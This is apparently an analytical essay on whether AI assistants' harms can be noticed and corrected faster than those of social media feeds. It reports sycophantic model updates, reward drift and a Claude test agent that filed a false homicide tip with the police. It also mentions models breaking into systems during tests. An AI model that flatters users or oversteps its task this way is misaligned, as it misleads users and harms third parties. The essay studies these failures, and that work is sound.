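The changes differ most in how long they took and how long they held.

| Change | From first known warning to change | Who measured the effect | Did it last? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook clickbait demotions, 2014–2017 | About a year | Facebook, without figures | Only with repeated rounds | Changed the proxy, then patched a symptom |
| "Meaningful social interactions", 2018 | Unclear | Facebook | Facebook scaled parts back from 2020 | Changed the proxy, with new harms |
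| Reshare prediction cut for health and civic posts, 2020 | Nearly two years | Facebook | Unknown | Changed the proxy for some topics |
| Angry emoji set to zero, 2020 | About three years | Facebook | At least until October 2021 | Changed the proxy |
| YouTube satisfaction surveys | Unclear | No public figure | Unclear | Changed the proxy |
| YouTube borderline reduction, 2019 | About a year | YouTube | Unclear | Patched a symptom |
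| Meta's demotion of news and politics, 2021 | Over two years | Talaga and colleagues | Reversed in January 2025 | Mostly patched a symptom |

Companies made these changes under pressure from journalists, users and politicians, but in every case the company chose the remedy, decided how far it went and kept the power to withdraw it. Outside limits imposed by law came separately, through statutes and court cases.

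Modern recommender systems also still optimize mainly for engagement, such as likes, clicks and replies, while surveys and user controls play a limited part, according to *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025). People rarely use controls such as a "see less often" button, and those controls often have little effect when used.

"Partly tamed" is a fair description in that platforms removed some of the worst side effects of engagement ranking, usually one to three years after a warning and mostly where they gave up little by doing so. But they did not replace engagement as the goal, and the harms stay reduced only as long as the companies choose to keep them that way. The ranking changes therefore support something weaker than the substantial correction claimed in Premise 1.

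## How fast assistants change and can be repaired

Facebook took about three years to stop rewarding angry reactions. Within five days, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, heard the complaints and restored the previous version. These two cases don't by themselves show that assistants are much easier to correct than feeds, because the comparison mixes three speeds that can differ widely: how often the product changes, how soon someone notices a fault, and how long the repair takes once the company has decided on one.

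Assistants change often. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its May 2024 launch, about one every ten weeks. Each update combined many small training changes that staff had tested separately. Updates came even faster in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for that August's release, lists new versions of ChatGPT's everyday model in May, June and August.

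How long a repair takes depends on the method. A company can rewrite the system prompt in an evening, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that this changes a model's answers less than further training does. Restoring an older version takes about a day and works only if the older version was sound. Retraining can take months.

### The update of April 2025

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the history of the April update from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then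 tried HH and found that it did too much to keep the conversation going and validated users too extravagantly.

Accounts differ on how clear that warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Depending on whether the testers had identified the fault or felt only a vague unease, OpenAI either released HH despite having detected the fault or had no reliable way to detect it. A sycophancy test might have settled the argument. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include one.

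A hypothetical example shows how the new reward signal, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, could weaken the main one. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the ratings signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone favors the candid answer. If the company adds the ratings signal at half weight and leaves the main signal unchanged, the candid answer totals 1.0 and the flattering one 1.05, so training favors the flattering answer.

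The ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who wrote that the update first went out with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects".

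OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Users complained right away. One jokingly asked ChatGPT whether a soggy cereal cafe was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI added the stopgap system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and began the rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers were trying not to cause new problems across the service.

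OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, gave a figure of 500 million users a week. HH was available for about five days, so at most roughly 500 million people used it, provided that the figure counts distinct people and held for that week. The true number was lower, perhaps much lower, because this upper bound assumes that every weekly user opened ChatGPT during those five days, used GPT-4o rather than another model, and got the new version even while OpenAI was still rolling it out or back. The bound also includes people who may have received ordinary answers, such as someone who asked only for a recipe.

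After August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the same share applied in April, up to 350,000 people with such signs could have used a chatbot that validated whatever they told it. This figure is a guess at how many vulnerable people the update could have reached, not a count of people it harmed.

### What fast releases do for correction

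The episode gives the hopeful argument important but partial support, because complaints alone got OpenAI to reverse the update, without a lawsuit or a regulator. OpenAI did this even though the update had been bringing people back more often. Facebook's managers were much slower to accept lower engagement.

But with fast releases, a proxy can also cause harm sooner. OpenAI took two days to give HH to all its users. It released HH because the model had passed the A/B test with the fault in place. The company first concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. Whether that helps depends on how it measures satisfaction. HH did well on daily return as well as on users' preferences, so it would probably also have passed a check on whether people kept coming back.

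A longer trial might have given a different answer, as Facebook's two-year clickbait experiment did. Nobody knows whether people would eventually tire of flattery as they did of clickbait, because OpenAI withdrew HH within a week. Frequent releases also make long trials difficult, since a company that replaces its model every ten weeks can't test one version for two years before deciding whether to keep it. It could leave a small group of users on an old model for comparison, but those users would miss every improvement, and the two models would soon differ in so many ways that the result would be hard to interpret.

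### The version OpenAI went back to

The restored version, which staff called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote after the HH episode that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering and annoying. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to restore an earlier version because GG had improved at math, science and coding.

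Facebook could set the weight of the angry emoji to zero and leave the rest of its feed's formula alone, but restoring an older AI model removes every improvement made since. A rollback therefore loses more the longer a fault has gone unnoticed. OpenAI could undo an update from the previous Friday and lose little, but undoing one from March meant giving up useful work.

There had been warnings before HH. In March, Altman and other executives received a series of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. They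 don't sort the cases by model version, so we can't tell from them how much GG contributed.

The main repair was GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, 2025, more than four months after GG. This time the company changed the proxy by scoring answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69 percent less often to free users and 75 percent less often to paying users than the GPT-4o version still in use that summer.

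HH changed ChatGPT suddenly, so users could compare Friday's version with Thursday's, and many of them noticed the same jump on the same weekend. Nobody can make such a comparison when a model drifts gradually. A/B tests can miss drift too, because they normally compare a new version only with the one before it. If each of six updates made a model 10 percent more sycophantic than the previous version, no single test would show more than a 10 percent rise, but the final model would be 77 percent more sycophantic than the original.

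### A case of drift that OpenAI traced

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless fault that spread in this way. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff checked it for verbal tics and found that its use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175 percent. The increase didn't seem especially alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after GPT-5.4, when the word had become hard to miss.

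The first clue was that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of all answers but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per answer elsewhere. OpenAI then compared training answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks without them. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets.

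The habit also spread to answers outside the Nerdy personality. As training rewarded playful answers, the model mentioned goblins more often, and some of those answers went into the data for later training, which strengthened the habit. In March 2026 OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and had the same habit. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding product, for the model to hold back, as a temporary fix until it could train a later model without the cause.

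About four months passed between the first measurement and the removal of the reward. Goblins were also an easy case, because anyone can count how often the word appears and OpenAI had no commercial reason to keep them. If a model gradually became more likely to side with its users, the change would be harder to measure. It would also tend to raise the ratings that the company watches, so staff would have less reason to look for it.

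### Launch checks since April 2025

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, try some updates on volunteers first, and publish the known limitations of each update. Most importantly, it promised to treat problems with personality and other behavior as grounds for stopping a launch, even when the A/B results looked good.

The company has since added a lot of testing. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 3, 2025 update to the default model, prepared with more than 170 mental health experts, cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80 percent. OpenAI also built new tests for emotional reliance and mental health around cases its models still got wrong. By GPT-5.5, OpenAI was estimating before release how often a model would produce disallowed content on a sample resembling real traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6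 Astra System Card* (2026) describes additional alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely, though OpenAI introduced these mainly because of Astra's ability to hack and act autonomously.

The August 2026 release shows how the promise to stop a launch works under pressure. OpenAI uses simulated users who try to draw the model into bad answers over a long conversation, and reports the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. The last column shows GPT-5.6 Sol, the version for paying users.

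| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 98.7% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Mental health | 98.4% | 99.6% | 98.1% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Self-harm | 81.6% | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

The share of messages about self-harm that broke policy rose from 3.3 percent in June to 9.9 percent in August. OpenAI called this increase statistically significant but released the model anyway, because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses. It said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

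This looks like April 2025, when live results also outweighed a warning from elsewhere. But the 2026 live trial checked for bad responses, while the 2025 one mostly measured whether users liked the model. The simulated conversations are deliberately hard, and the August model still did better on self-harm than the May one. OpenAI also published the decline. However, in May 2025 it had committed to blocking launches on the basis of imperfect measurements even when A/B tests looked good, and it had a chance to do so here.

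Tables like this one help readers detect drift because they compare a new model with several older ones, not just the last. These five versions don't show a steady decline on any of the three tests. But OpenAI warns that its tests and graders change over time, so readers generally can't compare scores across its reports, and outsiders could find it hard to see a decline over two or three years. The August report also has no section on sycophancy, although GPT-5's report included a sycophancy score a year earlier.

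### Did the repair last?

Outside evidence indicates that GPT-5's improvement was real. In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford and the children's media group Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots through the interfaces ordinary people use, found less sycophancy and less reinforcement of delusions in ChatGPT-5 than in ChatGPT-4o. Updated models still showed substantial levels of such behavior.

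Pressure in the other direction continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI made it "warmer and friendlier", adding phrases such as "Good question". OpenAI said its internal tests found no rise in sycophancy, according to the announcement quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on its user forum. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI reported that its everyday model did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the October version but still better than the August one.

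Other developers have also worked on sycophancy. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automated classifier on about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of them, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Guidance made up only about 6 percent of all conversations, so sycophantic guidance occurred in roughly one conversation in 200, and an average over all use would have hidden the problem almost completely.

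Claude's sycophancy rate was 18 percent when people argued with it and 9 percent when they did not. Anthropic therefore wrote artificial relationship scenarios that copied the ways people push back, had the model give two answers to each, and had another copy of Claude grade them. It then tested new models on real conversations in which earlier ones had already flattered the user, which makes changing course harder. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because so much else changes between models. Staff checked only a small part of the grading by hand, so a bias common to Claude models could have gone undetected.

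*Google Gemini sycophancy performance across models* (2026) records that Google listed reduced sycophancy among the safety improvements in Gemini 3. Rankings of companies deserve some caution, however, because a model can hold firm on facts and still tell users they were right in a personal quarrel. Gemini ranked last among the models tested on SycEval, a benchmark of whether models give in when users dispute facts, but first on ELEPHANT, which looks at validation in personal matters.

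The evidence from 2026 is most encouraging on factual claims. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a study in which users kept repeating a false statement to seven models. The most easily swayed model affirmed it in 12.3 percent of its responses and the firmest in 0.08 percent. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), which covers four years of releases, found that whether a model holds its position under pressure depends on its generation, which suggests an improvement across the industry rather than at one company. Because users are sometimes right, assistants also need to accept good corrections. *SycoBench-600* (2026) tests whether they do this as well as resist bad ones, and the seven assistants it covers vary substantially on both.

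Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By the end of that period, 6 of 11 findings about sycophancy and deception had largely disappeared, including the tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. But praise that matches the user's own preference had grown stronger than in the original study. Cheng (2026) found that when asked for personal advice, models affirm users' actions 49 percent more often than people do.

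This split fits a worry that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raised about GPT-5's new reward signal in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. Penalizing obvious flattery may teach a model to flatter in ways people don't notice, as it does with human flatterers. Repair has gone furthest where wrong answers are easy to check, but Queen and Zou's result doesn't prove that models learned subtler flattery. Developers may simply have worked harder on errors of fact, which are easier to grade.

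Frequent updates also limit how long these measurements stay accurate. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports that the behavior of one model endpoint (the address through which outside software reaches a model) completely reversed between two tests run within two months.

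## Who can see the harm

Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 because it appeared over a weekend and annoyed many of them. If a change is slow, or if people enjoy it, someone other than the user has to notice. That could be the provider (the company that runs the product), outside researchers or the general public, and each has access to different evidence.

| Observer | A public post | A personalized feed | A private conversation with an assistant |
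|---|---|---|---|
| User | The post and other people's replies | Their own feed, but nobody else's | Every answer they get, but not what other people get |
| Provider | The post, its views and its reactions | What it showed each person, and what they clicked or watched | The full text, including what users write about their beliefs and plans |
| Outside researchers | The post, if the platform lets them collect it | Feeds that volunteers share | Their own test conversations, and logs that users or the provider share |
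| The public | The post | Screenshots and leaks | Screenshots, lawsuits and whatever the provider publishes |

When someone posts a false claim publicly, a reader who knows better may correct it in a reply that other readers can see. When an assistant endorses the same claim in a private conversation, only the user sees it. The user can read the whole exchange but, as Li and colleagues point out, may not see the stored profile or the objective that shaped it.

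Feeds were already hard for outsiders to study, and Milli's and Piccardi's teams could do so only by recruiting users. Assistants are easier to study in one respect, because a researcher can put the same question to a model thousands of times, whereas a feed needs a real person's history before it has much to rank. Outsiders can therefore learn how assistants tend to answer, but finding out what people actually ask and how the answers affect them is much harder.

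### Harm that users like

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how flattering advice affects people who ask about a quarrel. They ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being a person in a dispute whom members of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized that person's behavior. In the third, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

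After the live chat, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25 percent more in the right than people who had talked to the critical one. They were also 10 percent less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behavior. The effects were larger for the imagined disputes, where willingness to repair the relationship fell by 21 to 28 percent. When participants wrote to the other person, half of the flattered group apologized or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

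The flattered participants rated the answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted the model more, and rated themselves 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions. They also didn't seem to notice the flattery. In a preprint of the same work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants mentioned the model's objectivity about equally often whether it had flattered or criticized them.

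These experiments compare a model that endorses the participant with one that disapproves, and have no neutral condition, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more contrite. The researchers deliberately used real quarrels that were ambiguous, and some of the participants whom the model flattered may well have been in the right. They also measured intentions straight after the chat and did not follow up on whether anyone apologized. The results are strong evidence that people prefer the advice that makes them less willing to make up, but weaker evidence about how many people end up worse off.

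The harm is hard to see mainly because users prefer the answers that cause it. People complain when they think something has gone wrong, and these users came away with an answer they liked and a better opinion of themselves. If they rate the answer at all, they will probably give it a thumbs-up. The person who never gets an apology may be worse off, but never saw the conversation and has no reason to connect it with the silence. The live chat lowered willingness to make amends by about half a point on a seven-point scale, which is too small a change for anyone to notice in their own life, though researchers can detect it by comparing hundreds of people in each group.

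Clickbait brought Facebook a steady stream of complaints. Flattering advice doesn't, and OpenAI's A/B tests missed it in April 2025 for the same reason.

### What providers can count

A provider has the conversations, so it doesn't have to wait for complaints. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.07 percent of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder calculated that 0.15 percent of roughly 800 million weekly users is 1.2 million people.

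Those people showed signs of distress or attachment, but that doesn't mean ChatGPT harmed them. In any population that large, many people are suicidal or psychotic, and some of them will write to a chatbot about it. The groups also overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice.

Rare signs are hard to count accurately, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose that 1,500 out of a million users show signs of suicidal planning, and that an automated detector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 4,990 by mistake, so nearly four in five flags would be wrong, and the total would be about four times the true number. A slight change to the detector could change the published figure a lot, so two companies with equally troubled users could report very different numbers.

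OpenAI had been storing conversations like these since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, but it did not add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models until this announcement, almost three years later. It could have counted these cases for most of that time but did not do so.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for subtler effects in conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person holds false beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or acts against their own values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as an assistant confirming a delusion or a user handing over one decision after another.

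The researchers took 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work. A stronger Claude model graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of potential harm, and on conditions that might make it worse, such as a user in crisis. Software then grouped similar cases and summarized each group, so the researchers could describe patterns without publishing anyone's words.

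Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Handing over value judgments or actions to a severe degree was rarer, though still more common than 1 in 10,000. In 0.048 percent of conversations, the text suggested that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and some of these users ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of it. In another 0.018 percent, users had taken an action that didn't seem to be their own, typically by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of conversations about software, which made up roughly 40 percent of all use.

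The study's data from ordinary use also support what Cheng's team found in experiments. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell below average where users had acted or judged against their own values, and those conversations often contained expressions of regret. People rated Claude lower once they had noticed a problem, and most of those with distorted beliefs hadn't noticed one. This is only a correlation, since nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid answer.

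The rates are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates. The screening step missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. In the validation test, over 95 percent of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a moderate case graded as severe still counts as within one level. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low, because someone who follows bad advice and regrets it may never come back to tell Claude.

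They also had to judge each conversation on its own. If someone asked for reassurance about the same grievance every evening for a month, the method would treat that as thirty unrelated conversations. To look for a trend over time, they had to use conversations that users had rated, because Anthropic keeps those longer than ordinary ones. In that sample of more than 500,000, the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether Claude had changed, the people who leave ratings had changed, or those people had become more willing to confide in it.

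### What outsiders can get

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 gives researchers a right to study feeds. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must let qualified researchers collect public data. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data to study risks to society, but the procedure for doing so opened only in October 2025. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

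Lawmakers wrote those duties for search engines and for services that spread users' posts. They might partly cover an assistant that searches the web, but a private conversation about a marriage is neither a search result nor a post. Researchers who want to see real conversations usually need someone's consent.

Sometimes the provider gives outsiders access to the evidence. After Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests in 2026, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. Anthropic gave METR wide access to transcripts and let employees share confidential information with it. The agreement ran for eight weeks at first, and both sides had to agree to any extension. This access is generous by the standards of the social media companies, but Anthropic chose the evaluator, agreed on the terms with it, and had already disclosed the incidents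 under review.

Users can also share their own logs. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of chat logs from people who had come to harm, in which more than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. Such a collection can show what users and chatbots said in bad cases, but not how common those cases are, because people whose conversations went well had no reason to contribute.

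Lawsuits make other conversations public. OpenAI has reported that a court grouped mental health cases about ChatGPT into a single California proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more. Families sue over a death or a breakdown, but small changes in attitude, such as becoming half a point less willing to apologize after using a chatbot, don't lead to lawsuits. Both lawsuits and donated logs therefore overrepresent acute harm, which falls on an identifiable person at an identifiable time.

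Privacy is a serious reason to limit outside access. People tell assistants about their illnesses, affairs and suicidal thoughts, and removing names doesn't do much to hide someone who has described their job, their town and their divorce. Studying gradual harm requires even more intrusive data, because researchers have to link one person's conversations over months. Li and colleagues want researchers to have access but warn that it must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance. They ask for consent, secure access, short retention and no more data than the research question requires.

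Keeping records only briefly prevents old confessions from leaking, but it also deletes the history needed to detect a slow change, as Sharma and colleagues found when they looked for a trend.

But privacy is a much better reason to withhold transcripts than to withhold rates. Sharma and colleagues published frequencies without publishing anyone's conversations, and released their prompts and grading scales so that other companies could run the same measurement. A regulator or a group of academics could write the questions, a provider could run them on its own servers, and an auditor could check that the provider had done so honestly. Users would give up little extra privacy, since the provider already has their conversations.

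### Harm spread over many acceptable replies

Even an outsider with full access could miss a harm by reading one answer at a time. Li and colleagues argue that AI safety work tends to do this. They use the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that depend on a history of use because people focus on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents.

In one example, a person keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible reading of events and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the person accepts and keeps supplying them, until the person finds it harder to consider others. A reviewer who saw any one of these replies alone would approve it.

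Practical difficulties partly explain the neglect. A tester can copy a dangerous answer, reproduce it and assign it to a team, but can't do the same with a user's gradual loss of confidence in friends. Measuring that loss means choosing an outcome, a period and a baseline, and people change for many other reasons in the meantime. Li and colleagues mainly warn that testers who find no unacceptable replies in a sample have learned something about the replies, but haven't shown that months of use are safe.

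Ifländer and colleagues make a similar case about emotional harm. They also suggest that long use can change what a person feels and notices, so that the person no longer registers what they have stopped caring about. If so, even careful interviews with users would miss the harm. But almost any contented user could then count as a victim, so the claim needs a test other than the user's own report, such as a comparison with similar people who used a different assistant.

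It is still uncertain how much gradual harm exists. Li and colleagues present their example as an illustration and cite experiments with mixed results. In one, using a sycophantic assistant for three weeks affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social interactions. In another, which lasted four weeks, the type of chatbot use researchers assigned had no significant effect on the outcomes they measured. Sharma and colleagues provide some evidence of gradual change within single conversations. Where Claude had the potential to distort beliefs, the distortion usually grew as the user asked for validation, received it and built on it.

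Providers have begun to look beyond single replies. OpenAI's launch tests now include long simulated conversations, and in 2026 OpenAI described work on recognizing risks that become clear only over time because the signs can be subtle and spread across many messages. So far that work covers self-harm and harm to others. For acute dangers, the accusation of neglect was fairer in 2024 than it is now, but it still holds for the slow, diffuse effects that Li's team has in mind.

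### A false tip to the police

AI assistants increasingly fill in forms, send messages and run programs as well as talk. These actions leave traces outside the conversation, which should make harm easier for other people to notice. An incident in Philadelphia in 2026 is a small test of that expectation.

On July 18 Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and performed tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the company's report, Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The model reached a page about an unsolved murder and used the police department's tip form to write that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description"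 nearby, although the page contained no description.

Neither the police nor Anthropic noticed the tip at first, although the police had it in their records from that night and Anthropic had a log of the model writing it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the notification email went to spam and that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, after 72 days. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7. Anthropic published its report two days later. The police called the delay unacceptable.

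The trace didn't help, because a false tip from an AI model looks like a false tip from anybody else. If an officer had read it, they would probably have wasted some work on a worthless lead without suspecting a software company. Outsiders who see the effects of an assistant's action need a way to recognize their source.

Anthropic's failure to notice is more telling because the incident happened in the company's own test, where no customer's privacy limited what it could monitor. However, the tip did little damage as far as anyone knows, and a company may watch a routine test less closely than the product it sells. Anthropic also disclosed the incident itself, and probably nobody else would have found out otherwise. Once it knew, it switched off live internet access for all internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

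### Logs that a machine can search

Much of this pessimism may not apply to AI assistants. Facebook could record what people clicked on but not what they came to believe, so researchers had to survey volunteers for months to find out. People who talk to an assistant often write down what they believe, what they plan to do, and sometimes how it turned out. The provider has all of this as text, and a language model can read far more of it than any team of moderators could. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for tests in which Claude had reached the open internet by mistake. A provider that can find four cases among 481 million transcripts can also look for users who grow steadily more certain that their neighbors are spying on them.

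The reply is right that a provider can see an assistant's effects on beliefs more easily than a platform could ever see a feed's. Sharma's study is an example. This is probably the best reason to think that harms could be noticed faster this time.

A search finds only what someone has decided to look for, though. A search for accidental internet access would not have flagged the Philadelphia tip, since Anthropic had sent that model to live websites on purpose. In early 2025 OpenAI's investigators weren't yet searching for psychological distress. Automated judges can also miss a harm. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training. Anthropic had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. On prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers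 were.

A log also stops when the user closes the app. If Claude drafts a message to a user's former partner, the log contains the draft but usually not the former partner's reply.

Seeing a harm doesn't oblige a company to act on it. Facebook's data scientists knew in 2019 about the harm from rewarding angry-emoji reactions, but the company didn't stop rewarding them until the following year. The provider of an AI assistant may be the only one able to detect a harm that users enjoy, and it also earns money from their enjoyment. OpenAI and Anthropic both published uncomfortable figures without any law requiring them to, but each chose its own definitions and timing, and an outsider couldn't use either set of figures to tell whether things had improved a year later. To make that possible, companies would have to repeat the same measurement on a schedule and let someone else check it.

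## Whether harm can be traced to the product

People can notice a harm without knowing its cause. Surveys show that depression among American teenagers rose steeply in the 2010s, as smartphones and social media spread, but researchers still disagree about how much of the rise social media caused. A cause can also be on record without anyone noticing it. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells a man to stop taking his heart medicine, and he does so and dies without mentioning the advice to anyone. A doctor who read his chat log could probably work out what happened within minutes, but nobody outside the company has read it.

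Attribution means showing that a product, or one of its features, caused a particular harm. With feeds and assistants, an investigator has to show first that the product put certain words or images in front of a person, and then that the person would have been better off without them. The first step is much easier with assistants than it was with feeds, but the second is still hard.

### Why feeds were hard to blame

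Platforms did not create most of what appeared in their feeds. If a girl stops eating after months of watching dieting videos, the people who made the videos, the ranking system that selected them and the classmates who sent her some may all have contributed. She also chose many of the videos herself. Li and colleagues draw on a theory of "reinforcing spirals", in which people's interests guide what they watch, which then changes their interests. The girl may have been anxious about her weight before she watched the videos, or the videos may have made her anxious, or both, and her viewing history could look the same in each case.

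Randomized trials avoid this problem by randomly assigning who uses the product. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Hunt Allcott and colleagues studied about 35,000 American users who agreed to deactivate one of the two platforms before the 2020 election. Some stayed off for six weeks and the others for only the first week. The six-week group scored slightly better than the one-week group on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram.

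An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, a change too small to notice in a friend or a daughter. A simple two-group trial would need about 4,400 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Effects can also vary widely between people even when the average is small. Li and colleagues cite research on adolescents in which social media use went with better moods for some, worse moods for others and little or no difference for the rest.

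Near-universal use also made harm harder to trace. Few teenagers stayed off social media altogether, and those who did probably differed from the rest in other ways, such as having stricter parents. A trial that takes one girl off Instagram also can't show what would happen if her whole class left. She may feel left out while her friends are still on it, so the trial could understate the benefit of everyone leaving together.

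### When the company's own model wrote the words

An AI assistant's answer comes from a model that the company trained and gave standing instructions, not from an outside author. A transcript shows the wording and order of the messages, and the company's records can add the time and the model version. Investigators can therefore learn whether the product or the user first raised a subject, and what the user had disclosed before the product gave its advice. Both are much harder to establish for a social media feed.

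Engineers can also look for the feature at fault by giving the same conversation to an older version of the model, or to the same version with its memory switched off, and comparing the answers. If the older version tells the man with the heart condition to call his doctor and the newer one tells him to stop his medicine, the update is probably at fault. They would have to repeat the test many times, because a model's answers vary. Even then, they wouldn't know what the man would have done if he had received the other answer.

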